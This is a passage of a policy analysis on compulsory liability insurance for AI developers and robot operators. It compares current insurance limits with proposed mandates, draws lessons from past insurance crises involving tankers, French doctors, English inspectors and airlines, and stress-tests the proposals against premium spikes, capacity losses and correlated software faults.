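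Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives. Anthropic could afford one, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is easily enough to pay for a $1 billion accident. But nobody has set that money aside for victims, and the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A victim who won a judgment in five years might find that the company had much less money left to pay it.

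Developers' contracts also shift risk to operators. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. Suppose a delivery company pays $200,000 a year for a model that guides its robots, and a fault in the model causes a $2 million accident. After paying the victim, the company's insurer can recover only $200,000 under the contract. Motor insurance premiums are lower because insurers can recover money from whoever was at fault. Where an AI developer's contract limits that recovery, the operator's insurer may have to include the cost of the developer's mistakes in the operator's premium.

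### How the limits compare with the mandates

| Requirement or threshold | Sum | Compared with known cover |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft, injuries in one accident | €2 million | Well within specialist limits |
| The same draft, ten deaths with a separate limit for each victim | €20 million | Close to Armilla's $25 million |
| The same draft, fifty robots with a separate limit for each crash | €100 million | More than double the largest specialist limit |
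| Property damage that triggers strict liability in the ARCH Act | More than $1 billion | Over three times OpenAI's reported maximum |
| Trout's suggested upper limit, if fully insured | $200 billion | Over 600 times OpenAI's reported maximum |

The sums in the Parliament's draft look easy to insure if each accident is separate. The amount would not stop a European robot operator from buying the cover, though the specialist policies written for chatbots are not proof that the operator could buy it. If one software fault counted as fifty accidents, the operator would need several insurers to share the risk.

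Small adjustments cannot close the gap for frontier developers. To meet a required minimum of $1 billion, OpenAI would have to more than triple its reported cover, and other developers would need the same amount at the same time. Even a more modest proposal exceeds what the market now provides. In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and co-authors from Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations suggested that private cover should pay about $500 million of the losses from each catastrophe before the rest of the industry contributed. OpenAI's policy would pay at most 60% of that.

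### Retreat or early growth

CSIS thinks the exclusions could slow the adoption of AI across the American economy, because many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as effectively prohibited. It relies partly on the Geneva Association, which assessed generative AI against nine conditions for an insurable risk. AI failed three and raised serious difficulties on five. One problem is that nobody can say what an average claim costs. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion. Customers also know far more about how they use AI than their insurers do. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025, most answers were based on opinion because underwriters collect little data about customers' use of AI.

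Part of this case is weaker when applied to the mandates. The test treated generative AI as one risk, but a legislator needs to know about a particular activity, such as street deliveries. Insurers also point to US lawsuits involving generative AI, which rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the largest category that Insurance Journal lists was patent claims, at 11.9% of cases, followed by copyright and then privacy and similar claims. Those cases explain why insurers are nervous about AI in general, but they provide almost no information about how often a robot will injure someone.

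CSIS also has a potential conflict of interest, because Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, paid for its report, which recommends licensing them. The facts about filings and limits do not depend on that recommendation. Businesses' demand for cover is well documented. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

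Sharkey and Abraham would expect that demand to end the shortage. According to CSIS, they predict that fears about whether insurers can cover AI will turn out to be overblown or baseless. As they note, insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies. CFC and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both began selling AI cover without government help, which supports this view.

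The main disagreement is about how long a market would take to develop. Cyber insurance, which Sharkey and Abraham take as their model, took roughly twenty years to grow from small policies in the late 1990s into a major line of business, and insurers learned much of what they know from a series of huge data breaches between 2013 and 2017. If an AI market matured as slowly, it would prove them right, but too late for a developer who had to be insured by 2028. Abraham's own account of the 1980s shows that cover can also disappear for months at a time in a functioning market. A business with a legal duty to insure could not lawfully operate during those months, which would make CSIS's phrase about prohibited activities literally true.

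The evidence so far supports Sharkey and Abraham for ordinary businesses that need a few million dollars of cover, and CSIS for frontier developers, whose broker has said insurers lack the capacity. It is not yet clear what will happen to injury cover in standard policies, because that depends on renewals.

Legislators can also influence the supply of cover through their choice of liability rule. Mark Geistfeld, a tort law professor at New York University, argues that broad strict liability would raise total insurance costs. When nobody was careless, a victim's own health insurance often pays for treatment. Strict liability would shift more of those bills to the operator's insurer, which also has to pay lawyers and investigators. This is a reason to keep any list of activities subject to strict liability short while cover is scarce.

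A 2025 article in *The Geneva Papers*, an insurance journal, examines how new EU rules affect insurability. The timing of those rules has since become worse for insurers. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which the Commission had expected to help underwriters. Those duties now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, nearly a year after the directive takes effect, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, almost twenty months after. Until then, underwriters will have to price the new claims without them.

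### Signs that a market can bear a mandate

A government can learn more before claims come in. Through its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical disasters, such as a cyberattack on several cloud providers. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI. State regulators could also compile the exclusions they have approved into a national overview, as CSIS suggests, and require insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring such declarations for cyber risks in 2020.

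With that information, a legislator could turn Insurance Europe's general preconditions into specific checks for each activity on the list.

| What to check | The market can probably bear a mandate | The duty is premature |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Several insurers with separate backers have given firm quotes to typical firms | One insurer sells the cover, or all the sellers depend on the same backers |
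| Harms | Policies expressly cover injuries to bystanders | Policies are silent, or renewals increasingly carry exclusions such as CG 40 47 |
| Limits | Every firm with the duty could buy the required sum at the same time | The sum exceeds the largest policy anyone has bought |
| Price | Small firms can afford it, and safer firms pay less | Premiums depend only on revenue, or insurers are selling at a loss |
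| Shared faults | Insurers have estimated the loss from one model failing everywhere and still offer cover | Insurers exclude such a failure or have never estimated it |
| Reinsurance | Contracts include AI and continue after the duty begins | Contracts exclude AI or end before the duty begins |

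## Learning from mandates that lost their insurers

A market that passes all of these checks could still fail later. French doctors and the world's airlines had bought liability insurance for years before their insurers withdrew. American shipowners and English building inspectors also had to prove that they could pay claims, but their usual insurers would not supply the proof. In all four cases officials had to find a way for work to continue, and each solution had drawbacks.

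### Oil tankers in American waters, 1990–1996

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. The act requires most ships of more than 300 gross tons in American waters to have a certificate of financial responsibility, which shows that someone can pay for a spill up to the legal limit. The US Coast Guard's interim rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), required the owner of a large tanker to show the ability to pay the greater of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, which was $120 million for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons. The owner could show this with insurance, a surety bond, another company's guarantee or its own assets.

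Shipowners bought nearly all their affordable pollution cover from their own mutuals, the protection and indemnity clubs. The clubs' ordinary policies were no use as proof, because a club could refuse to pay if the owner had broken the policy's terms. Under the "pay to be paid" rule, it also reimbursed owners only for claims they had already paid, so if an owner went bankrupt before paying, the club owed the victims nothing. The act therefore required any guarantor to let victims sue it directly, and ruled out most of the usual defences.

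The clubs feared that American courts would make them pay without limit, because the act removes the owner's liability limit in cases such as gross negligence. The Coast Guard answered that a guarantor could never owe more than the sum it had guaranteed. It added that the clubs already accepted being sued directly by claimants elsewhere, under an international convention that makes the owner's limit almost impossible to break. It believed the clubs were really objecting to the American liability rules, which only Congress could change.

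The clubs went on insuring their members against spills but would not sign the guarantees. One club, West P&I, confirmed its refusal in *OPA 90* (December 1994) but told its managers to help members use other schemes. The Delta Queen Steamboat Company, which ran two paddle steamers on American rivers, had $500 million of pollution cover from a club but could not use that policy to prove it could cover the roughly $7 million required for its larger boat. The Coast Guard refused to exempt the company, saying that the law allowed no exemptions and that other guarantors could easily supply so small a sum.

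Some in the industry predicted that trade with the United States would stop, which the Coast Guard called the "train-wreck" scenario. The Coast Guard considered letting owners count club membership as an asset towards the required sum, but rejected the idea because a club could still have used its defences against victims. In July 1994 it went ahead with the requirement, although two of the most likely replacements for the clubs were still setting up. Tankers had until 28 December 1994 to comply, tank barges until July 1995, and most other ships until their old certificates expired, at the latest by the end of 1997. To attract guarantors, the Coast Guard listed the few defences they could use and let them cancel with 30 days' notice, instead of the 60 it had proposed for loaded tankers.

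Two new Bermuda companies, Shoreline and Firstline, took most of the tanker business, and the deadline passed without disrupting oil supplies. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping conceded this at a congressional hearing in June 1996 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997), but he recalled that shipowners had been unsure of that outcome for much of the last quarter of 1994. A Coast Guard official at the hearing put the cost of the certificates at about $70 million a year. The Coast Guard's worst-case forecast had been $450 million.

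The new companies guaranteed only ships that belonged to a club, so the club remained the main insurer and the guarantor paid if the club did not. The Coast Guard's final rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996), confirmed that every dollar the club paid reduced the amount the guarantor owed. If a ship had a $40 million guarantee and its club paid $39 million of the claims, the guarantor would owe at most $1 million.

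Witnesses from the shipping industry told the House committee that this money was wasted because the clubs always paid. Horrocks had heard of only one case that might lead to a claim on a guarantor. He also recalled that the clubs had charged tankers an extra $80-odd million a year to cover the added risk of American spills, so the guarantees cost nearly as much as the extra insurance, though almost nobody used them. The industry had always opposed the act, but its figures are consistent with the Coast Guard's. The guarantees did ensure that victims would not be left with nothing if a club refused to pay or an owner went bankrupt.

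The cost fell hardest on smaller firms. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million company that hired tankers to carry oil ashore from larger ships, said it had paid more than $1 million towards certificates in 1995. It could not raise its prices because a large competitor used its own assets as proof that it could pay, and so paid no guarantor. Many more owners did the same after 1994. The Coast Guard called this "far from an ideal method", since a company can spend its assets without the Coast Guard noticing. According to West P&I's *Trading to the USA*, the main clubs still do not provide American certificates.

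### French doctors and hospitals, 2002

In France, a law of 4 March 2002 made liability insurance compulsory for health professionals and hospitals, according to *L'indemnisation des accidents médicaux* (2002), from the legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). The law also put a duty on insurers, and a central pricing bureau was supposed to step in if they turned a doctor away.

Most of the doctors affected had bought such insurance voluntarily for years, so the new duty was not the only reason insurers withdrew. The health minister, Jean-François Mattei, blamed insurers' inability to limit how long their cover lasted, according to a written answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Patients may claim many years after an operation, so without a time limit an insurer could not close its accounts for any year. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dix ans de crise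 pour les spécialités à risque* gives another cause. After 11 September 2001, two American insurers left the whole European market, and thousands of French specialists lost their cover.

In *Assurance responsabilité civile médicale*, a question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy said that three of the sector's largest insurers were leaving, including ACE Europe and Saint-Paul. According to another question, about 700 obstetricians in private maternity units received letters ending their cover on 1 January 2003. Without cover, they could not have delivered babies lawfully. Parliament had designed a pricing bureau as a safeguard for this situation, but the government had not yet set it up. A third deputy said this delay had led to a general deadlock.

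A report by the Sénat, the upper house, records that Mattei brought doctors, insurers and patients' groups together on 7 October 2002. A temporary co-insurance pool opened on 2 December for anyone who could not find an insurer, according to the minister's later answer. On 30 December Parliament amended the March law. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2002-1577 du 30 décembre 2002* (2002) explains that the amendment defined what counts as a claim, to adapt policies to injuries that appear long after treatment. Four days later, a ministerial order dealt with exempting some public hospitals from the duty to insure.

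The amendment also moved part of the cost of infections caught in hospital to ONIAM, a public compensation office. Patients could still receive compensation, but the public paid more of it. The change probably weakened hospitals' financial incentive to prevent infections.

Doctors kept some of the remaining risk. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une situation connue depuis des années*, the law created gaps in cover that exposed specialists to personal ruin. As a deputy later noted, insurers could cap what they paid, provided the cap was at least €3 million. If a court awarded €5 million for an injury at birth, an obstetrician with the minimum cover could owe the other €2 million. Few doctors could pay that, so the family might not receive it.

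The repair took years. The government extended the pool into 2004, according to a later ministerial answer, and a law of January 2007 made insurers keep covering doctors for three months after giving notice. Public money also began to pay part of the premiums. The Assemblée nationale's record gives the example of an obstetrician who receives €12,000 towards an €18,000 premium. Doctors can now find cover, but four companies collected 80% of the premiums in 2023. The French insurance supervisor, the ACPR, warns in its *Rapport sur données relatives à l'assurance de responsabilité civile médicale* that a sudden exit by foreign insurers could still cause disruption.

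### English building inspectors, 2019

Builders in England could ask either the local council or a private "approved inspector" to check that their work met the Building Regulations. The Building Act 1984 required private inspectors to have insurance from a government-approved scheme. The approval criteria set the minimum sum insured, the largest excess (deductible) and the exclusions a policy could contain, according to the broker Griffiths & Armour (2021). An inspector who could find only a policy with wider exclusions could not lawfully use it.

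The Grenfell Tower fire in 2017 led to a surge of claims about unsafe cladding, and insurers had collected too little in premiums to cover them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019) explains. Insurers became reluctant to cover fire safety for anyone in construction. During 2019 such cover disappeared from the professional indemnity market, according to the Built Environment Journal, published by the surveyors' professional body, RICS. Surveyors who could not find a policy that met RICS's rules could ask it for a dispensation. Inspectors had to meet the ministry's rules instead, and RICS's *PII availability update* criticised the ministry for its "unwillingness to react".

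*Government Action Required on Professional Indemnity Insurance* (2019), an appeal from the inspection firm Assent Building Control, reported that insurers had stopped offering new contracts to building inspectors. In late July it counted three affected firms. By September, some inspectors had reportedly stopped work. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) feared for thousands of construction projects. Builders did have a fallback that French patients lacked, because councils could take over the inspections if they had enough staff.

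The government was slow to accept that its own rules were part of the problem. On 1 July 2019 it told Parliament that insurance was "principally a matter for the firms concerned and their insurers", in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2019) reproduces. It nevertheless brought in new criteria from 1 November, which dealt with defence costs, excesses, cover after an inspector stops trading and insurers' power to cancel a policy from the start. MHCLG's *Approved inspector criteria* lists these topics. (MHCLG was the housing ministry.)

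The ministry changed the requirements again in 2021. Griffiths & Armour told their clients that the approved policies now covered only an inspector's legal duties and treated fire-safety problems differently. The new terms applied to every inspector from 1 July 2021, even partway through a policy. The firm's *Approved Inspectors Professional Indemnity Scheme Update 2022* (2022) announced that the policy limit would apply to all claims together instead of to each one, and would include legal costs.

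That last change can remove a lot of protection without changing the sum on the certificate. Suppose an inspector has a £5 million limit and faces three claims of £4 million in one year. A policy with a separate limit for each claim pays all £12 million, while one with a single limit for the year pays at most £5 million, minus legal costs. The inspector owes the rest, and if the firm is small, the building owners will probably bear it.

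### Airlines after 11 September 2001

Airlines needed third-party liability insurance to obtain landing rights and lease aircraft, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Aviation Terror Insurance Capacity Increases* (2008). Much of the pressure to insure came from airports and leasing companies, which set their own minimum amounts of cover. A government therefore could not have kept its airlines flying just by suspending its own insurance rules.

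The September 2001 attacks showed insurers that terrorists could use an airliner to cause enormous losses on the ground. Within days, every aviation insurer gave seven days' notice that it would cut third-party cover for war and terrorism. From midnight on 24 September, an airline could have at most $50 million of this cover in total. *War Risk Insurance* reports that some airlines had carried as much as $2 billion before the attacks, and that $750 million was fairly routine. The cut threatened to ground flights because airports and leasing companies required more than $50 million, Wastnage reported for FlightGlobal.

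Governments provided the missing cover themselves. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reported that it wrote to its member states to speed this up. Britain gave its airlines a free indemnity, at first for 30 days. The United States covered losses above $50 million for six months and then extended the cover by two months, Insurance Journal (2002) reported. If terrorists had caused $1 billion of damage with another American aircraft that winter, the airline's insurer would have paid the first $50 million and taxpayers would have been liable for most of the rest.

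Private insurers returned while Britain's free indemnity was still running. Brokers put together a policy covering up to $1 billion and sold it to more than 50 airlines, at a price Insurance Times described as very high. A later programme led by AIG offered $1 billion per event and $2 billion in total, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Airline insurance available*.

The American government found it harder to stop insuring airlines. It had begun charging premiums for its war-risk policies, and the programme did not expire until 11 December 2014, according to the FAA's *Aviation Insurance*. By then taxpayers had backed the airlines' war-risk cover for more than thirteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* reports that the private market had stabilised in the meantime. Government cover gave airlines less reason to buy private cover and insurers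 less reason to develop it.

### What each response kept and gave up

| Response | Where | What it preserved | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guarantors | American shipping | The full required sum and victims' right to claim directly, without public money | About $70 million a year, with the heaviest burden on small firms |
| Narrower required cover | English inspectors, French doctors | Permission to work, at a price insurers would accept | Compensation for late, large or repeated claims |
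| A public fund for part of the liability | French hospital infections | Patients' compensation and insurers' willingness to sell | Public money and some of the hospitals' reason to take care |
| A temporary state guarantee | Airlines | Nearly all the old cover, within days | Public money if disaster struck, and an easy exit |

Only the state guarantees worked fast enough for a market that disappeared in a week. The Coast Guard first proposed its rule in September 1991, so potential guarantors had more than three years to prepare, and shipowners were still unsure of them in the final months. A regulator therefore cannot rely on new companies to fill a sudden gap in cover. But a firm deadline probably helped to create these companies, since Shoreline and Firstline would have had nothing to sell if the Coast Guard had given in to the clubs.

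Narrowing the required cover is tempting because it costs the government nothing, and the public can easily miss it, as with a new exclusion. English building owners might have learned of the change only after an inspector's policy had run out of money. The French government was more open about the tradeoff because it moved a specific cost to a public office, where voters could see it, though the gaps in doctors' cover were less obvious.

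France also combined its responses in a sensible order. The pool offered doctors cover immediately, which allowed Parliament to settle the lasting changes before the obstetricians' policies ended. The government could have avoided most of the emergency by having the pricing bureau ready in March, but a bureau alone would have struggled if the insurers it relied on had left the country.

In three of the four cases, events outside the duty to insure caused much of the damage. A fire in London and an attack in the United States frightened insurers, who then also refused customers with no special duty to insure. Only the shipping dispute was mainly about the terms of the duty. But inspectors without compliant cover had to stop working, whereas surveyors could continue if they had a dispensation.

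### How far the cases apply to AI

Insurers had decades of records on medical claims, oil spills and building defects, so when they returned, they could estimate the cost of an ordinary year and argue only about the extreme cases. AI insurers have no such records. The aviation case suggests that this may matter less at a high enough price, because insurers had no record of attacks like those of September 2001 and still offered $1 billion of cover soon afterwards. But they knew how many aircraft were flying and roughly how each could cause harm, and no one can tell them that much about a new frontier model.

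The shipping solution would not transfer easily to frontier developers. Shoreline and Firstline only had to promise payment if a club failed to pay, since the clubs still provided their $500 million of cover. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is far too little to support a similar guarantee worth billions. The model fits street robots better. If ordinary insurers would cover a robot's accidents but refused to accept direct claims from victims, a separate guarantor could accept those claims instead.

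Governments were also under strong pressure to keep maternity units open and aircraft flying. When insurers refused cover, governments changed the rules or supplied the cover themselves, and never treated the refusal as a sign that the activity was too dangerous. Weil's plan counts an unaffordable premium as a sign that the system is working, so it depends on a government that is willing to accept the insurers' judgment.

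A government could probably accept a small robot company losing its insurance, but would find this much harder with a frontier developer whose models run inside hospitals, banks and government departments. If such a developer expects a rescue, the threat of losing its insurance will do little to make it careful. Trout's plan is at least explicit that the state will carry the largest risks, though the American airline programme suggests that the state may carry them for longer than it intended.

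The four cases were included because their insurers withdrew or refused cover, so they cannot show how often mandates fail. Estimating the chance that an AI mandate would lose its insurers would also require counting the mandates that kept theirs, such as compulsory motor insurance, which most drivers can renew without difficulty.

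## Testing each proposal against a premium spike and a loss of cover

No AI insurance mandate has yet been through a shortage of cover, so anyone drafting one has to test it on paper. Four shocks bring out most of the gaps:

- Premiums rise fivefold for the same cover.
- Capacity halves, so insurers will risk only half as much money on AI in total.
- Insurers renew their customers' policies but add an AI exclusion.
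- An insurer cancels a policy halfway through the year.

A fivefold rise in premiums is severe but plausible. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, found that by 1993 the price American insurers paid for protection against natural disasters, relative to expected claims, was five to seven times its historical average. In 2001, the airlines' insurers gave only seven days' notice before withdrawing cover.

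The table treats the withdrawn directive as if it had become law. The last column combines the mandate in Trout's 2025 article, including its fallback of a mutual or a forced pool, with his 2024 proposal for the government to insure what private companies cannot.

| | Parliament's 2020 text | Withdrawn directive | Weil's scheme | Trout's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums rise fivefold | Operators that cannot pay must stop | Nobody must stop | Developers that cannot pay must slow down or change course | Developers must pay, and large ones probably can |
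| Capacity halves | Operators that insurers drop must stop | Nobody must stop | Depends on whether the required minimum also falls | Developers form a mutual, or the government makes insurers sell through a pool |
| Insurers exclude AI | Operators whose policies have the exclusion must stop | Nobody must stop | Depends on which harms the law requires policies to cover | The policy no longer counts, so the mutual or pool must replace it |
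| Insurer cancels mid-term | The operator must stop when cover ends | Nobody must stop | The developer must presumably stop until it finds another insurer | The developer must presumably stop, and may have no other insurer to ask |
| Who may continue uninsured | Operators of unlisted systems, and listed operators with an accepted corporate fund | Everyone, unless another law requires insurance | Firms that are not frontier developers | Firms that are not frontier developers |
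| Who pays victims if there is no cover | The system's operators, up to the caps | The provider or user at fault, if it has the money | The developer, and perhaps the rest of the industry or the government | The developer, with the government taking uninsurable losses |
| Main unanswered question | How long an operator has to replace lost cover | Who pays if the liable firm is insolvent | Whether the minimum changes with capacity | What developers do until a pool exists |

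The directive would have let every firm keep operating through all four shocks, but the people those firms injured would have risked going uncompensated. Under the 2020 text, firms would also lose their permission to operate, and there would still be no fund to compensate victims of an operator that kept operating illegally.

A fixed minimum also means that a capacity shortage can force some operators to stop. Suppose 1,000 operators each need €2 million of cover, and insurers cut the total they will risk from €2 billion to €1 billion. Insurers could then cover only 500 operators in full, and the other 500 would have to stop operating. If the minimum could fall to €1 million, all 1,000 could continue, but each victim would have less insurance to claim against.

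If its insurer excluded AI injuries, an operator could breach the European Parliament's text, which requires "adequate" cover, without noticing. An injured person could then recover only what the operator owned. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which models the January 2026 exclusions for professional firms, assumes that a firm's own capital is 15% of its insured limit, so a firm with a €2 million policy could pay €300,000. The number of modelled cases in which a firm's solvency limits what it can credibly promise rises from three to eleven out of 24. Because the 15% is an assumption, the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

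Cancellation can leave past accidents uncovered. If a robot injures someone in March, the insurer cancels in June and the victim claims in September, a claims-made policy would not normally pay. In Weil's scheme, cancellation is also a sanction, because insurers can make continued cover conditional on safety fixes. A regulator would need to know whether a developer lost cover because it refused a fix or because its insurer was leaving the market.

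Trout's scheme is the least sensitive to price. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and he expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. His mandate would require about $2 billion or more. If a pool charged the same rates for $2 billion, the premium would be $120–200 million a year, and a fivefold rise would take it to $600 million–$1 billion. Anthropic could afford that. But two to four years of such premiums would add up to the limit, so a developer would do better to save the money. Trout's ban on pure captives would stop the developer from counting those savings as insurance.

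### A small operator and its large rival

Suppose a small firm runs 20 delivery robots and must hold the €2 million of injury cover that the 2020 text appears to require. At a premium of 1% of the cover, the policy costs €20,000 a year, and the firm makes a profit of €80,000 after paying for it. If the premium then rises to 5%, or €100,000, the extra €80,000 wipes out the firm's profit, even though its robots are as safe as before.

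A large rival makes €40 million in profit a year, mostly from delivering parcels by van. If it buys the same policy, the extra €80,000 is 0.2% of its profit. Insurers would probably charge it more because it has more robots. With 200 robots and ten times the premium, it would pay an extra €800,000, still only 2% of its profit.

The small firm might survive by raising its prices. If its robots make 80,000 deliveries a year, it needs to charge €1 more per delivery. The rival has the same reason to charge more if its insurance has also gone up by €4,000 per robot. But the 2020 text would allow firms to rely on an existing corporate insurance fund, and a rival with one could keep its prices unchanged and wait for the small firm to close. OMI Petrolink complained of this kind of competition when it had to buy certificates for its tankers.

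Renewal dates can have a similar effect. If prices jump in January, a firm that renews that month pays the higher price immediately, while one that renewed in December keeps the old price for almost a year.

Trout expects that a law accepting captives would divide frontier developers in the same way. The largest would insure themselves, and the others would depend on insurers that might refuse them. His ban on captives is partly meant to protect competition, but if insurers withdrew before a mutual or pool was ready, it would leave all developers, including the largest, without lawful cover.

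Small firms shrinking is not always bad. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. It made firms insure clean-up costs that exceeded their own assets, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. Small firms then produced less and did much less environmental damage. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and some high-cost production that may have done more harm than good stopped.

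This is good evidence that a mandate can improve an industry by pushing some firms out. But the Texas rule made firms pay for damage whose cost they had previously escaped through bankruptcy, whereas the robot operator was already paying €20,000 for its risk, and the extra €80,000 did not reflect any new danger. Large robot operators also may not have better safety records than small ones.

### One faulty update and 5,000 accidents

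Now suppose that 5,000 operators use the same navigation software. One faulty update causes an accident at each of them, and every claim reaches the €2 million limit. The insurers owe €10 billion. The limit restricts the size of each claim but not the number of claims. Cutting the limit to €1 million would leave victims with less, and the insurers would still owe €5 billion.

The effect on premiums is just as large. In the table below, each operator has a 1% yearly chance of a €2 million claim. In one column the accidents are unrelated, and in the other they all come from a shared update that has a 1% chance of failing. As in the earlier example, the insurers' investors want a 10% return.

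| | Unrelated accidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | €100 million | €100 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | €160 million | €10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the €100 million of basic premiums | €60 million | €9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | €6 million | €990 million |
| Premium per operator, before expenses | €21,200 | €218,000 |

The €160 million would pay for 80 claims, a number that unrelated accidents would exceed less than once in 10,000 years. The premium for the shared fault is more than twice the €100,000 that wiped out the small operator's profit. In practice insurers would charge less, because the same capital can also support policies against unrelated risks. But they would be reluctant to risk €10 billion on one company's software.

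An insurable risk is normally required to have a bounded maximum loss, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes this among its criteria. A cap on each accident bounds the loss on a single policy, but the insurer's total loss still depends on how many policies it sells. Its obvious response is to sell fewer, and under a mandate the operators it turned away would have to stop operating.

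A court could reduce the total by treating the update as one "operation" under the 2020 text, with a single €2 million limit for all the injuries. The loss would then be easy to insure, but the victims of each accident would receive €400 between them. If the software company counted as a backend operator, it would be jointly liable for every accident, so an "adequate" policy might mean €2 million of cover or €10 billion.

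*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) warns that broad promises of compensation can fail when many injured people claim at once. It proposes separating ordinary losses from shared shocks, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the government commit in advance to paying the largest losses. None of the four proposals in the shock table guarantees the full €10 billion.

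The accident could also set off the other shocks. Froot and O'Connell estimate that, after adjusting for each contract's exposure, a $10 billion natural disaster raised average reinsurance prices by 19–40% and reduced the amount of protection insurers bought by 5–16%. After a comparable loss from AI, an operator using different software might pay more or lose its cover even though its own robots had worked perfectly.

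### Whether a lack of cover is a good reason to stop

Weil regards it as "the system working" if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford its premium. The argument is sound when the premium measures the harm the developer is likely to do. Suppose a project would earn $50 million a year before insurance but cause $80 million a year of expected harm to other people. An $80 million premium would stop it, and society would be $30 million a year better off.

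But suppose the expected harm is only $20 million, and the other $60 million of the premium pays for the insurer's capital and its uncertainty. The developer faces the same bill and abandons the project, but now society loses $30 million a year.

Weil could reply that capital is a real cost of the project, since victims of a rare disaster will be paid only if someone has set the money aside. That reply is fair when capital is at its normal price, but much weaker when a hurricane has used up reinsurers' money and driven the price up.

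He defends the charge for uncertainty as a "tax on opacity and misalignment", which developers can reduce by making their systems easier to examine. An experiment by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, gives some idea of the size of this charge. They asked American insurance professionals to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some versions, two expert firms agreed that the chance of damage was 1%. In others, both gave a range of 0.5–2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

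When the probability was uncertain, the insurers wanted 25–30% more on average for a one-year policy. Much of this increase could be arithmetic, because the midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, a quarter more than 1%. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers also charged 8.5% and 13.9% more, respectively, when the experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

Experts disagree widely about the dangers of frontier AI, and one developer cannot settle that disagreement by publishing its test results. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) found in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all dislike ambiguity, so a surcharge for it can enter the price at several stages. That surcharge gives developers a reason to be open only about what they can explain.

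Interest rates also affect a developer's premium, regardless of its conduct, as they affected premiums in the 1980s crisis. An insurer that expects to pay a €100,000 claim in ten years needs about €46,000 today if it can earn 8% a year, but about €68,000 at 4%. The effect would be stronger for injuries under the 2020 text, where victims could have 30 years to claim.

Trout also wants a mandate, but he calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". He sees a lack of cover as a market failure that the government should correct. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), he proposes that the government insure the risks that private insurers cannot, and use the fees to fund research into reducing those risks.

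One of his examples shows how much a price can rise without any change in the customer's behaviour. After the attacks of September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. But insurers had previously included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge, so the old price was plainly too low. Harrington and Danzon likewise looked for the causes of the 1980s crisis in the years before it, when cover was cheap.

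A firm may have done nothing to cause a premium rise and still have been in business only because its insurers were undercharging. This possibility supports Weil's position. A regulator should therefore judge whether a new premium is too high by comparing it with expected claims rather than with last year's premium.

### How to tell danger from a shortage of insurance

The most useful sign of a capital shortage is a price rise for firms whose risk has not changed. Froot and O'Connell used this comparison to study American reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994. Insurers might learn something about freezes, or about buildings in New England, from a severe winter there, but they learn almost nothing about earthquakes in California. If earthquake cover also becomes more expensive after such a winter, reinsurers have probably lost capital. Froot and O'Connell concluded that capital shortages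 explained most of the price movements, and found only limited evidence that insurers were revising their view of the risks.

Comparing customers with and without recent claims is easier, but less reliable. Reinsurance News published Gallagher Re's figures for one January renewal, when American insurers with no catastrophe losses faced rises of 25–50% and those with losses faced 45–100%. Some of the rise that both groups faced may reflect a new view of hurricane risk rather than market conditions, because a Florida insurer that one hurricane missed is still exposed to the next.

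If the software in one company's street robots fails, a regulator could check whether premiums also rise for robots with unrelated software, and whether the same insurers have raised their prices for warehouse machinery.

In *Study of Texas medical malpractice claims* (University of Texas at Austin, 2005), Bernard Black and three co-authors examined insured claims against Texas doctors from 1988 to 2002. After adjusting for inflation and population, they found no upward trend in the number of large payouts or their average size. The total cost of a large claim, including legal costs, rose by only about 1% a year. Yet premiums rose steeply after 1998, and the researchers thought the insurance market was the most likely cause.

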